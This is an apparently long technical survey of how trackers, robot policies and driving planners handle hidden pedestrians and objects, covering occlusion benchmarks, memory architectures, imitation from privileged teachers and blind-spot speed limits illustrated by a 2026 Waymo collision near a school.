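Khurana, Dave and Ramanan (2020), in *Detecting Invisible People*, measured how much precision a tracker loses when it also reports its predictions for hidden people. They used the MOT-17 street and shopping-mall videos, counted a person as hidden when less than 10% of the person was visible, and deleted tracks after 30 frames, or one second at 30 frames a second. They gave each system five guesses per person to allow for uncertainty. DeepSORT, which reports only its matched tracks, found 17.7% of the hidden people. When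 they made it report its predictions as well, it found 30.2%, but its precision fell from 71.9% to 29.5%, meaning that about seven in ten of the reports that did not match a visible person matched nobody at all.

A fixed age limit handles this trade-off badly because it treats the person as present up to the limit and as gone one frame later. The tracker can instead give each track an existence probability, separate from the uncertainty about position, as Krejčí and colleagues do. Suppose a hidden pedestrian has a 10% chance in any second of leaving for good, perhaps through a shop door. If her existence probability starts at 90%, it should fall to 69% after 2.5 seconds and 31% after ten. A planner can then slow down in proportion to this probability.

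When to delete the track then depends on how much worse one error is than the other. If hitting a person is a thousand times worse than slowing down for nobody, the break-even probability is about one in a thousand, which this pedestrian's track would take over a minute to reach. In practice the car could ignore her sooner, because her possible positions would by then be spread over so much of the street that she would be very unlikely to be in any one spot.

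### Where a missed detection counts as evidence

A tracker can delete a track more confidently if it knows which places its sensors can see. Lidar provides this information with little extra work. When a beam bounces off a surface, the space between the sensor and the surface must be empty, and the space beyond is unknown. *What You See is What You Get* (2019) uses this to mark small cells of the surroundings as free, occupied or unknown, and combines successive sweeps into a probability that each cell is occupied. The tracker then treats a missed detection as evidence against a pedestrian's track only if her predicted position is in a free cell.

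*Sensor Visibility Estimation* (2022) distinguishes between field of view, visibility and detectability. Field of view depends only on where an object is relative to the sensor. Visibility also takes into account other objects in the way. Detectability adds the weather and the object's properties, such as its height and material. A visibility map therefore overstates what the sensor will detect in fog. The map is useful when two sensors disagree, because a blocked view can explain why one of them detected nothing.

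The van example shows the benefit of using the map. Two seconds after the pedestrian disappears, the filter's estimate puts her 0.7 metres short of the point where she will come back into view, with a standard deviation of 1.3 metres. If she is still around, there is a 31% chance that she is already in view. If the car then takes its first look since she disappeared, with the 95% detector, and finds nobody, that chance drops to about 2%, and almost all the remaining probability lies behind the van. The miss mostly changes the estimate of where she is. The probability that she exists falls only from 0.90 to 0.86, whereas it fell to 0.31 after one miss in the filter that ignored the van.

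Khurana and colleagues built a version for a single camera. A neural network estimates the distance to the nearest surface at each point in the image, and their tracker compares this with the predicted distance of each missing person. If the person should be clearly in front of that surface, the tracker deletes the track. If the two distances are close, it withholds the prediction for that frame but keeps the track. This check raised precision from 33.1% to 47.7%, but the share of hidden people found fell from 31.3% to 28.6% because the tracker wrongly dropped some real people. Such errors are to be expected, since distance estimates from one camera are rough.

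Their final system also adjusted its motion uncertainty for each person's distance from the camera, and found 32.0% of hidden people with 52.6% precision. It gave a spread of possible positions that widened while a person stayed hidden. When the researchers replaced its constant-speed prediction with two neural networks built to forecast pedestrians' paths, the results got worse.

The position of the object blocking the view can also be uncertain. Earlier trackers that calculated the chance of detection from other objects' positions used a single best estimate for each of those objects. Krejčí and colleagues average over where the other objects might be and whether they exist, so the tracker doesn't assume that a van is blocking the view when the van may not be there.

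Some trackers also use other cameras. When the tracker in *Fully Distributed Multi-View 3D Tracking in Real-Time* (2026) loses an object, it first keeps moving the object's estimated position along its predicted path, a method called shadow tracking. If another camera can see the object, the tracker uses that camera's measurements instead. It can also start a track for someone its own camera has never seen.

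### Training trackers on hidden objects

Assuming that a hidden object keeps moving at constant speed fails badly when something carries it away, as when a closed hand moves a cup. *Object Permanence Filter for Robust Tracking with Interactive Robots* (2024) addresses this with a filter that identifies which neighbouring object is blocking the view and uses that object's observed position to update the hidden object's estimated position. The filter also updates the uncertainty of its estimate.

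Some researchers have tried to train networks to keep track of hidden objects. Object permanence is psychologists' term for the understanding that things continue to exist out of sight. An early test for machines was LA-CATER, a set of computer-generated videos from 2020 in which cones cover a target object and sometimes carry it off. Its creators trained a network to predict the hidden target's box from the boxes of the visible objects. *Tracking through Containers and Occluders in the Wild* (2023) extended the task to outlining the hidden object and whatever covers or contains it, and noted that realistic training videos were scarce.

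*Learning Object Permanence from Videos via Latent Imaginations* (2023) presented Loci-Looped, a network that can feed its own predictions back to itself when an object disappears. In synthetic videos of objects moving at constant speed, 96.6% of its tracks ended within a 10% error limit after an occlusion, while versions without the feedback loop tracked poorly. But in *iSEE*, Paudel, Chhatkuli and colleagues (2026) ran Loci-Looped on the harder scenes of LA-CATER, and it resumed the right track after only about a quarter of occlusions longer than four seconds.

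Paudel and colleagues' system learns without human labels. When a track's response to the current image falls well below its earlier peak, the system stops updating its record of the object's appearance and updates only the object's estimated position. It learns to do this from the places where objects reappear. The table shows how often each system put a returning object back on its original track. SlotContrast is the method that iSEE extends, and RAM is a 2022 tracker trained with human labels.

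| Videos | Seconds hidden | SlotContrast | iSEE | RAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LA-CATER, fixed camera | 0.2–1.0 | 63.4% | 95.1% | 90.2% |
| LA-CATER, fixed camera | 1.0–2.1 | 27.3% | 86.4% | 95.5% |
| LA-CATER, fixed camera | 2.1–4.2 | 20.4% | 91.8% | 85.7% |
| LA-CATER, fixed camera | Over 4.2 | 23.9% | 77.5% | 88.7% |
| KITTI, real driving | 0.1–2.2 | 29.0% | 48.4% | 87.1% |

On real driving video, iSEE still loses the car about half the time, even though the occlusions are short. Its estimates of where hidden objects are also depend on a fixed camera. With a fixed camera, it scored 80.5 out of 100 on objects hidden behind others, against 57.8 for simply leaving the object where it was last visible. With a moving camera, as on a car, the scores were 54.4 and 51.4. The advantage was much larger for carried objects, at 46.3 against 13.6. iSEE spreads probability over many image positions,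 but it reduces them to one point and draws a box of the old size around it. The output is a plausible guess with no indication of how uncertain it is.

BeyondSight, the driving system from Papais and colleagues, passes hidden objects to its planner. One part of the network projects every known object forward in time without using the new images, another updates the objects from those images, and a third merges the results. The researchers added labels for objects that returned no lidar or radar signal to nuScenes, a public set of driving recordings, then trained and tested the system on it. On hidden objects, BeyondSight reached an average precision of 0.249 on a scale from 0 to 1. SparseDrive, the system it extends, scored 0 with the standard labels and 0.021 with the new ones. Two parts of BeyondSight's mechanism also scored 0 when trained on the standard labels, so neither the extra memory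 nor the new labels would have been enough alone.

| Seconds hidden | Hidden objects that BeyondSight kept | Its reported hidden objects that matched nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | 62% | 85% |
| 2–4 | 53% | 89% |
| 4–6 | 35% | 98% |

The last column shows a serious problem for a car that brakes for everything on its list. BeyondSight attaches a confidence score to each object, so a planner could discard the objects with the lowest scores. But Papais and colleagues describe its internal estimates as learned representations, not calibrated probabilities, and propose uncertainty-aware memory as future work. The labels for hidden objects also have a weakness, since about a third of those in the quality check came from interpolation or forecasting, and the benchmark leaves out sudden stops and turns behind an obstacle.

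The planner's average distance from the human driver's recorded path fell from 0.61 to 0.54 metres. In 600 samples where hidden traffic came near the car's planned path, the collision rate halved, but the rates were so low that the difference amounts to very few collisions.

### Networks that predict video

Some robot developers hope to avoid separate trackers by planning with a network that has learned from video how scenes unfold. Such a network would need to keep track of hidden objects itself. *MemoBench* (2026) tested video generators on 360 clips in which objects leave the view and return, and none scored above 0.6 for bringing them back. Some scored well on consistency only because they barely moved the camera, so little left the picture. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Object Permanence in World Models*, have since released 1.5 million training samples aimed at this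 weakness, along with a 300-question exam on which they compared 14 generators.

In *Tracking Is Not Permanence*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) tested whether V-JEPA 2, a video network from Meta, keeps track of a ball that passes out of view, by examining its internal features rather than a generated video. The network has an encoder, which turns the visible parts of a video into numerical features, and a predictor, which fills in the features of the missing parts. The researchers made pairs of synthetic videos that differed only in a hidden strip, where a moving ball either continued or vanished, and checked which version the prediction resembled more. In the middle-sized of three models, the prediction was closer to the video with the ball in 92% of 60 scenes just after the ball passed out of view, but in none of them 0.27 seconds later. The other two models also lost the ball within 0.3 seconds.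 When the researchers also hid 90% of the rest of the picture, as in the network's original training, the middle-sized model kept track of the ball for 1.1 seconds, while the other two did no better than before.

The encoder still held the information after a box closed over a ball. A simple classifier could read the box's contents from the encoder's features with at least 91% accuracy for the full 3.5 seconds. The same classifier found the ball in 2% of scenes when applied to the predictor's output half a second after the box closed. Cosmos, a network from Nvidia that predicts video piece by piece, did better when the box stayed still, predicting that the ball was inside in 87% of 30 scenes after 2.1 seconds. When the box moved, it predicted this in 23% of scenes.

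More training quickly changed these results. After 3,000 steps on synthetic scenes with containers, V-JEPA 2's predictor placed the ball in the box in every scene, for up to 2.9 seconds. But it had learned a fixed expectation. In the hidden-strip test, it still placed the ball in the strip in 65% to 100% of scenes for the first 1.6 seconds, even when the end of the clip showed the strip empty. These percentages are shares of scenes. The network makes a single prediction and gives no probability that the ball is there.

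The container training also raised the middle-sized model's score on IntPhys, a standard test of intuitive physics, from 84.2% to 93.3%. Training on similar scenes without containers raised it to 94.3%, but networks trained that way still lost track of a ball inside a box. A high IntPhys score is therefore poor evidence that a network will keep track of a pedestrian who is hidden behind a van.

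## Training agents to remember under partial observability

Many robots have no tracker or list of objects. They run on a policy, a rule that turns the agent's input into its next action, which engineers train rather than write by hand. A trained policy can allow for a pedestrian hidden behind a van only if its network can store information about her and has learned to use it. Training can also produce a policy that acts confidently, as if it had information that its input doesn't provide.

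### Two corridors that look the same

State aliasing occurs when two different states of the world give the agent the same observation. A policy that receives only the current observation must behave the same way in both, even if they require opposite actions.

*Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes* (Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan, 1994) uses a problem with two states and two actions to show how much reward an agent can lose when it cannot tell the states apart. The problem can be pictured as a delivery robot in a building with two identical corridors. The robot should turn left at the end of corridor 1, which takes it to corridor 2, and right at the end of corridor 2, which takes it back to corridor 1. Each correct turn earns one point. A wrong turn loses one point and returns the robot to the start of the same corridor. If each turn counts for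 0.9 times as much as the one before, earning a point at every turn forever is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10.

| What the robot can use | What it does | Total discounted reward |
|---|---|---|
| Which corridor it is in | Turns the right way every time | 10 |
| The current view | Always turns the same way | −8 at best |
| The current view | Tosses a coin at each turn | 0 on average |
| The current view and its own last turn | Alternates left and right | 8 at worst |

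A robot that always turns left earns a point if it starts in corridor 1, but it then reaches corridor 2 and turns the wrong way there forever. Without memory, the robot does best in the long run by tossing a coin. If it turns left with probability p, it averages −(2p − 1)² points a turn, because it spends most of its time in the corridor where its preferred turn is wrong. This average is highest at p = ½, where it is zero. Remembering its last turn recovers most of the lost reward. Singh and colleagues point out that larger rewards and penalties can make the loss arbitrarily large, even when the robot confuses only two states.

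Real policies get stuck in the same kind of loop. *ActiveArena* (2026) reports two examples from π0.5, a vision-language-action model that keeps no lasting record of what it has done. In one task, the robot placed the medium-sized block in a row, then kept going back to move it instead of looking for the small one. In another, it inspected the colour on the back of an object, lost that information once the colour was out of view, and kept returning to check it without ever putting the object in the right place.

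### Ways to give a policy a memory

The simplest remedy is to stack frames, which gives the network the last few images at once but loses anything older. A recurrent network keeps a fixed-size set of numbers, called its hidden state, and updates it with each observation. This memory has no built-in time limit, but the network has to learn what to keep. A transformer can store earlier observations and learn which ones to consult, but it needs more computation as the history grows. Developers can also train one part of the network to estimate the parts of the world the agent can't observe, and let the policy act on that estimate.

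*Deep Recurrent Q-Learning for Partially Observable MDPs* (Hausknecht and Stone, 2015) made an early comparison of two kinds of network trained to play Atari video games in which each frame had a 50% chance of being blank. One network received the last ten frames together. The other was recurrent, received one frame at a time, and trained on ten-frame stretches, so both learned from the same length of history. At Pong, the recurrent network scored 12.1 and the frame-stacking network −9.9, but Pong was an outlier. Over ten games the recurrent network had no systematic advantage, and at Beam Rider it scored 618 against 1,686. Its more useful strength was in coping with blank frames it had not met in training. When the researchers trained both networks on normal games and blanked frames only in testing, both lost points, but the recurrent network kept a larger share of its score.

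Storing one fact for a long time is now fairly easy. In a test from *Does Learning Recurrent Networks Matter in Partially Observable RL?* (2026), the agent receives a single yes-or-no cue, then a run of blank observations, and must report the cue at the end. A standard recurrent network called a GRU was always right after delays of up to 128 steps, and a newer design called an LRU was always right after up to 512. When their recurrent parts were frozen instead of trained, the GRU was still always right up to 128 steps and the LRU up to 256.

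Replacing a stored fact is harder than retaining one, and an agent that cannot overwrite an old cue acts on a stale observation. *Memory Retention Is Not Enough to Master Memory Tasks in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested agents in a maze where each new corridor brings a new cue. One agent, SHM, succeeded every time with a single corridor, but with three or five it typically got through one fewer than required.

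Recurrent memories can also be slow to train, because the training signal has to pass back through every update. *Memo* (2025) found that, in a maze where the agent had to remember a clue for 10,000 steps, a recurrent summary took ten times as long as a transformer to first reach full reward, and then could not stay at that level. *MEMBOT* (2025) trained its belief estimator before the policy, and kept 65% to 80% of its performance when half the observations were missing. Methods that model the hidden state explicitly need representations and update rules designed for each task, according to *Memory Retrieval in Visuomotor Policies for Long-Horizon Robot Control* (2026).

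Giving a robot more history can make it perform worse. *BPP* (2026) describes the "copycat" problem, in which a policy learns to repeat its previous action because, in smooth demonstrations, the next action usually resembles the last one. *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction* (2025) found the opposite fault in newer policies, which make little use of past actions. The paper's remedy is to train the network to predict past actions as well as future ones.

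### What memory adds on robot benchmarks

Two benchmarks consist of tasks that a robot cannot solve from its current view. *RMBench* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has nine simulated tasks, such as returning a block to the pad it came from. *Benchmarking and Enhancing Skill-Level Memory for Partially Observable Robotic Manipulation* (Shi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduces HIDE, a set of 15 tasks that includes searching drawers and pressing a button a given number of times. Both teams also used physical robots.

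| Tasks | Policies without lasting memory | Policies with memory |
|---|---|---|
| RMBench, simulated | π0.5: 10.4% | MemoryVLA: 19.4%; Mem-0: 42.0% |
| RMBench, physical | π0.5: 5.8% | Mem-0: 22.5% |
| HIDE, simulated | π0.5: 14.4%; SAM2Act: 42.7% | SAM2Act+: 51.2%; SEEK: 62.9% |
| HIDE team, physical | π0.5: 13% | SAM2Act+: 47%; SEEK: 89% |

Memory accounts for only part of these gaps. SAM2Act gets 42.7% on HIDE without memory, so the rest of SEEK's design accounts for much of its lead over π0.5. A fairer comparison is between SEEK without its window of recent interactions, which succeeded in 46.7% of attempts, and SEEK with a window of six, which succeeded in 62.9%. Mem-0 was also trained on labels for the steps within each task, which most of its rivals did not use.

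Chen and colleagues found that a memory can mislead a robot. Mem-0 stores an image of the scene from the start of each step. On a task of covering blocks with lids, removing this image raised the success rate from 68% to 92%. The robot already had the information it needed in another part of its memory, and the image biased it towards where the lids had been when the step began.

A general-purpose model with no special robot memory has the highest score on a benchmark of this kind. Jedlicki, Sethi and Yang (2026), in *Can a Frontier VLM Serve as a Robot Policy for Memory-Dependent Manipulation?*, connected OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to a simulated arm and kept the entire episode in its context window. It succeeded in 92.1% of 800 episodes of RoboMME, a set of 16 memory tasks, while the best trained policy on the public leaderboard scored 60.8%. In two of the tasks, containers cover coloured cubes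 and then change places. The model scored 96% and 98% on these, while the trained policy scored 25% and 34%. In four of its failures with containers, the model lifted the correct first container but then tried to set it down beyond the arm's reach.

But each decision took 18 seconds on average, and the simulator was paused during each one. Faster policies remain far behind. *MolmoSpaces-CommonSense* (2026) found no openly released general-purpose policy that had a memory and could run in its setting. The paper's own combination of a pointing model and a grasping policy retrieved the right hidden mug 28% of the time, compared with 17% for grasping a mug at random.

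An explicit record of objects, closer to the trackers in the previous section, can also work well. *OCC4M* (2026) reports 87.3% success with such a record in six conditions where a policy with a learned memory of past frames stayed below 10%. *OCC4M* acknowledges that poor settings or demonstrations may have contributed to that policy's low scores.

### Copying a teacher that could see more

Engineers often train a policy, the student, to copy a teacher. In a simulator, the teacher can be a program with access to everything, including objects hidden from the student's camera. This access makes the teacher good at the task, but the student has to copy decisions without the information behind them. *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (2020) attributes the resulting shortfall in the student's performance, called the imitation gap, to "policy averaging".

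Suppose a student learns to drive by copying a teacher that can see through parked vans. One van in ten hides a pedestrian who is about to step out, and the teacher passes that van at 5 mph and the others at 30 mph. All the vans look the same to the student. If training penalises the squared difference in speed, the student learns to pass every van at the average speed, 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 5 = 27.5 mph. If it learns the probability of each action instead, it slows down for one van in ten, chosen at random. More demonstrations would not help. A sensible driver with the student's view might pass every van at 15 mph or edge out to look around it, but the teacher never demonstrates either because it already knows what is there.

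According to *RAIL* (2026), the gap disappears when the teacher's extra information makes no difference to the teacher's action once the student's observation is known. Otherwise some error always remains, and small errors at each step can add up, taking the student into situations that the demonstrations do not cover and from which it cannot recover.

*Look Before You LEAP* (2026) studied the same problem in a model that answers questions about images. The student receives the whole image, while the teacher, a copy of the same model, receives only the relevant part. To match the teacher after training, the student would need to detect when its view is inadequate, find where to look, and then answer. The teacher's examples cover only the answer, so a student trained on them learns to respond as though it had looked closely.

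One fix is to train the teacher and student together. *Student-Informed Teacher Training* (2024) does this and reduces the teacher's reward when its actions differ from the student's. In the van example, this would push the teacher to slow down at every van, making it a slower driver but allowing the student to copy it.

### Treating one's own choice as evidence

A sequence model, such as a language model, predicts the next item in a sequence from everything before it. A model trained on records of experts at work can predict what an expert would do next, and can then act on those predictions. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) explains how acting this way can make the model sure of things it never observed.

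In their example, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. The experts in the records knew which was which and always opened the right one. The model doesn't know, so it gives each box a probability of ½ and picks box 1 at random. Its choice then becomes part of the sequence from which it predicts. In the records, everyone who opened box 1 found the prize, so conditioning on the choice gives

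$$P(\text{prize in 1} \mid \text{opened 1}) = \frac{1 \times \tfrac12}{1 \times \tfrac12 + 0 \times \tfrac12} = 1$$

This is correct for an expert's choice, which depended on where the prize was. The model's choice did not. The correction is to treat the model's action as an intervention, written do(·), meaning that the model set the action itself. If it picks box 1 with probability q wherever the prize is, then q cancels:

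$$P(\text{prize in 1} \mid do(\text{open 1})) = \frac{q \times \tfrac12}{q \times \tfrac12 + q \times \tfrac12} = \tfrac12$$

The model should learn only from what it finds in the box, because learning from results does not correct the error if the model also counts its own choices as evidence. Ortega and colleagues' second example is a slot machine with five arms. The best arm pays out 75% of the time and each of the others 25%. The expert pulls the best arm 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. If the model treats its own pulls as the expert's, each pull multiplies the odds that the arm is best by six. A loss divides those odds by only three, so every losing pull still doubles them.

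| Losing pulls in a row on one arm | Belief that it is the best arm, own pulls treated as evidence | Same belief, own pulls treated as interventions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.08 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.01 |

Ortega and colleagues ran each version three times for twenty rounds. The version that treated its own pulls as evidence settled on a wrong arm in two of the three runs, while the version that treated them as interventions was mostly pulling the best arm by the end of every run.

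Self-delusion could explain why the language model in the household simulation described earlier favoured a wrong belief as soon as it acted, although that experiment did not test for the cause.

To remove the error through training, the model has to choose its own action and then learn what an expert would have done at that point. This requires access to an expert during training. Fixed recordings are not enough, because once the model departs from the recorded action, the recording no longer shows what would have happened next. The problem is small when the observations already reveal what the expert knew.

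### Uncertainty that comes from limited training

An agent can also be uncertain about something in plain view. Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021), in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, imagine a robot that feeds otters and trains in a limited number of zoos. It can find the otters by peeking through the windows of each enclosure, which works 95% of the time, or by reading a hand-drawn map. With enough practice it reads every training map perfectly, so it learns to use the map instead of peeking. But it may misread the map of a new zoo, and if it reads fewer than 95% of new maps correctly, peeking would have been better.

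Ghosh and colleagues describe this as an epistemic POMDP, a partially observable problem in which the agent can't observe which of the worlds consistent with its training data it is in. They tested the idea with an agent that had to name the item of clothing in a picture and guess again whenever it was wrong. Standard training produced an agent that always gave the same answer to the same picture, so when its first guess about a new picture was wrong, it repeated that guess indefinitely.

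Suppose an agent must keep guessing what a new picture shows until it is right, and the training data justify a probability of 0.8 for a shirt and 0.2 for a coat. An agent that remembers its failed guesses can try "shirt" first and then "coat", which gives 0.2 wrong guesses on average. Without memory, the best policy is to guess at random in proportion to the square roots of the probabilities. The agent then guesses "shirt" twice as often as "coat" and makes 0.8 wrong guesses on average. If it always guessed "shirt", it would never finish when the picture showed a coat, which happens one time in five.

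Ghosh and colleagues' method, LEEP, trains four policies on different samples of the training levels and penalises each for differing from a combined policy. The combined policy can still take any action that at least one of the four favours. After training on 200 levels of each of four video games, LEEP did better on new levels than a standard method in three games and matched it in the fourth. When trained on only 50 maze levels, the standard method ended up worse on new mazes than the random policy it started from, while LEEP avoided this decline. Ghosh and colleagues call LEEP a crude approximation because four policies can represent only a few of the possible worlds.

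### Acting on a reading that is several steps old

Even a correct sensor reading is slightly out of date, because sensing and computation take time. Suppose a robot hand is approaching a cup and at each step either moves forward 4 cm or waits. Its latest camera image is two steps old and shows the cup 10 cm away. If the hand has moved forward twice since then, the cup is now 2 cm away and another move will knock it over. If it has waited twice, the cup is still 10 cm away. This is state aliasing again, because the image is the same in both cases, but the robot can tell them apart from its last two actions.

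For a delay of k steps, the remedy is to replace the state with an augmented state that contains the last observed state and every action since:

$$x_t = (s_{t-k},\, a_{t-k},\, \ldots,\, a_{t-1})$$

This restores the Markov property, because the probabilities for the next augmented state depend only on the present one and the new action. At the next step, the agent receives the state that followed from s_{t−k} and a_{t−k}, drops a_{t−k} from the list and adds its newest action. *Delays in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) explains that anything older would be redundant. To estimate the present state, the agent starts from s_{t−k} and runs the prediction step of the belief update once for each action on the list. *Delayed Reinforcement Learning by Imitation* (2022) notes that a constant delay in carrying out actions leads to an equivalent problem.

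In *Reinforcement Learning with Random Delays* (2020), a standard learner that ignored a one-step delay got near-random results on the simplest task, but it succeeded once its input included past actions. However, as the definition in *Delayed homomorphic reinforcement learning for environments with delayed feedback* (2026) implies, the number of states augmented in this way grows exponentially with the delay. With five possible actions and a delay of four steps, each original state becomes 625. When readings arrive irregularly, *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Impaired Observability* (2023) adds a count of the steps since the last new reading.

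The list includes only the agent's own actions. If someone else moved the cup during the last two steps, the agent can allow for this only through its transition probabilities.

### Gaps longer than those in training

A trained memory is most reliable over the time spans it was trained on. In *Physical Time as a Missing Dimension of Robot Policy Memory Dynamics*, Liang, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained policies on ten readings a second and then tested them on five. In one task, the robot sees a brief cue and must cross a passage six to nine seconds later. A policy with a GRU succeeded in 92% of trials at the training rate and 4% at half that rate. The network had in effect learned to count readings, and at half the rate it received half as many in the same time. Also giving it the interval between readings raised success at the half rate only from 4% to 5.3%.

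Liang and colleagues' own memory builds elapsed time into the update. After an interval Δ, it moves from its old contents h towards new contents ĥ:

$$h' = e^{-\Delta/\tau}\,h + (1 - e^{-\Delta/\tau})\,\hat h$$

The network sets ĥ and the time constant τ. If these stay fixed, one interval of 0.2 seconds has exactly the same effect as two of 0.1 seconds. The time-aware memory succeeded in 97% of trials at both rates. In a second task, the robot had to match the speed of a target that had passed out of view. A policy without memory succeeded in 9% of trials. The GRU succeeded in 40% at the training rate and 10% at half that rate, while the time-aware memory succeeded in 55% and 53%.

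Elapsed time can also mislead a policy. In *Is Your Robot's Memory Just a Clock?*, Zhang and An (2026) studied a RoboMME policy that must pick up and place a cube a set number of times and then press a button. Its memory holds 32 frames spread evenly over the episode, each stamped with its time. When the researchers made the robot pause twice for five seconds, successes fell from 47 to 16 out of 50, and the failures were nearly always because it pressed the button too early. When they kept the pauses out of its memory, the success rate returned almost to its original level.

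The demonstrations ran at a steady pace, so elapsed time alone predicted the number of completed repetitions 89% of the time, and the policy learned to rely on it. Speeding up the time stamps made the policy stop early, and slowing them down made it do extra repetitions. Removing the time stamps and retraining did not fix the problem, because frames from the pauses still filled part of the memory. Adding pauses to the training data did not fix it either, and made the policy worse at counting. A memory that collapsed any stretch where nothing changed recovered at least half of the lost successes, but it relied on information from the simulator that a real robot would have to estimate.

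These two findings are compatible. A hidden pedestrian keeps walking, so estimating her position requires knowing how much time has passed. The number of cubes a robot has placed does not change while it waits. A general-purpose memory has to handle both kinds of fact, but demonstrations at a steady pace provide no training signal for distinguishing them.

Agents with memory can fail completely when information stays visible for a different length of time than in training. In a simulated reaching task from *Beyond Sliding Windows* (2025), the goal appears briefly, disappears and later moves. When the timing differed from training, recurrent and transformer policies quickly fell to 0% success, like a network with no memory. A policy that had learned which four observations to keep did much better, even under extreme changes in timing. In the maze with repeated cues, a design called FFM could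 handle longer or more numerous corridors than it had trained on, while SHM and a transformer called GTrXL could handle only shorter or fewer corridors.

A network of this kind may work or may fail abruptly when a pedestrian stays hidden longer than anyone in the training data, and its output may not show which has happened. The Kalman filter in the previous section is less capable in most respects, but its uncertainty keeps growing while the pedestrian is out of view.

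## Moving safely when someone may be hidden

A tracker or a trained memory can retain only what the sensors have already detected. If a person has been hidden the whole time, the car can allow for her only by adjusting its speed and position. A collision in Santa Monica, California, on 23 January 2026 shows how much speed and position matter.

### The collision in Santa Monica

The preliminary facts come from NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). At about 8:30 a.m., a driverless car run by Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had just dropped off a passenger in front of an elementary school. It turned left and drove north, empty. Five vehicles were queuing for the stop sign in the oncoming lane. A nine-year-old got out of the last one by the right rear door, on the side away from the Waymo, and crossed quickly between her vehicle and the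 Chevrolet Suburban in front of it. The Waymo was travelling at 17 mph and braked, but hit her near its front right headlight. She fell, then walked to the kerb with minor injuries.

The speed limit there was 25 mph, but a 15 mph school zone had ended about 40 feet earlier. NHTSA opened an investigation into whether the car had exercised "appropriate caution" near a school at drop-off time, with children nearby (*Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school*, 2026). It later asked Waymo how the company identifies school zones and determines the speed limit in them. Police said the girl had crossed outside a crosswalk and away from the crossing guard, according to Axios' *Feds investigating after Waymo robotaxi hits a child near a school*.

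Waymo said in *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) that its car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before hitting her. According to Waymo's model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph.

Both federal investigations were still open in June 2026, according to *Waymo says it built a better benchmark for comparing robotaxis to humans* (2026), and in September the NTSB still described its facts as preliminary. The car seems to have behaved better after the impact than the Cruise car did in 2023. It stopped almost at once and stayed in its lane until a remote worker, who had called 911, directed it to the kerb.

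The 14 mph figure came from an older Waymo model called NIEON, which stands for a non-impaired driver with eyes on the conflict. *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2026) explains that NIEON "inherits the pre-conflict behaviors" of the system under evaluation. The modelled human was therefore also driving at 17 mph when the girl came into view, so the comparison measures how well each driver reacted, but not whether 17 mph was a sensible speed. Reactions do matter, since in 16 simulated conflicts based on fatal crashes in Arizona, Waymo's system prevented 12 collisions and NIEON prevented 10.

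Koopman makes this objection in *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*. He argues that the car should be compared with a careful driver who slows down for visible risks, and that a child appearing between stopped vehicles at school drop-off is an ordinary event. Waymo's car was already travelling 8 mph below the limit, but the company did not say whether this was out of caution or because the car had just turned a corner. Waymo (2026) has since introduced a model called ReD, which can also represent a driver who slows down before any conflict arises. The announcement gives no ReD result for Santa Monica.

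### The speed limit set by a blind spot

Suppose a person could step out at a distance d ahead of the car and stand still in its path. The car travels at speed v, takes t seconds to react and then brakes at a constant rate a. It covers a distance vt before the brakes act. Braking to a stop takes v/a seconds at an average speed of v/2, which adds v²/(2a). To stop in time, the car needs

$$v t + \frac{v^2}{2a} \le d$$

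Solving for the highest safe speed gives

$$v_{\max} = -at + \sqrt{a^2t^2 + 2ad}$$

With a reaction time of 0.3 seconds and braking at 7 metres per second squared, a car at 17 mph travels 2.3 metres before it brakes and 4.1 metres while braking, or 6.4 metres in all. If a person may appear 4 metres ahead, the car can stop in time only if it is travelling at 12.7 mph or less.

| Distance at which someone may appear | 0.3 s reaction, dry road (7 m/s²) | 1 s reaction, dry road (7 m/s²) | 0.3 s reaction, slippery road (4 m/s²) |
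|---|---|---|---|
| 2 m | 8.0 mph | 4.0 mph | 6.7 mph |
| 4 m | 12.7 mph | 7.3 mph | 10.3 mph |
| 6.4 m | 17.0 mph | 10.7 mph | 13.5 mph |
| 10 m | 22.2 mph | 15.1 mph | 17.5 mph |
| 20 m | 33.0 mph | 24.9 mph | 25.7 mph |

The formula also gives a rough estimate of how a lower speed would have changed the Santa Monica collision. The reaction time and braking rate are assumptions, not Waymo's figures. Under these assumptions, a car braking from 17 mph travels about 5.9 metres after the girl appears and hits her at 6 mph, half a metre before it would have stopped. From 16 mph, it would have stopped short of her. From 15 mph, the speed limit 40 feet earlier, it would have needed only 5.2 metres to stop.

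A driver who starts from the same place at 17 mph and hits her at 14 mph must have reacted about 0.3 seconds later than the car. Even with that later reaction, the driver would have stopped in time from about 13 mph. By this estimate, approaching 4 mph more slowly would have helped more than the car's quicker reaction did. Other plausible reaction times and braking rates change these speeds by less than 1 mph.

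The calculation treats the girl as standing still in the car's path, but she was crossing from its left and had almost reached its right side. A slower car might also have given her time to get clear, as happened in most of Volvo's simulations of the Tempe crash.

The car's speed of 16 mph was not necessarily safe. The safe speed depends on the nearest place where someone could appear, and the girl may not have appeared at the nearest one. If a child appeared 4 metres ahead, a car travelling at 16 mph would still be going about 11 mph when it hit them.

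### Imagined road users at the edge of view

Waymo had reported similar collisions before. *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (Nyberg, Gautier and Tumova, 2026) lists three from 2023 and 2024. A city bus hid the other road user in one, a delivery truck in another and an SUV in the third. A planner that checks its route only against objects it has detected will not slow down for a road user it cannot detect.

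The simplest remedy is to add a phantom, an imaginary road user that the planner treats as real. The software places it just beyond the edge of the visible area, because a person there could reach the car's path soonest. The planner then chooses a speed at which the car can avoid both the phantom and the real objects.

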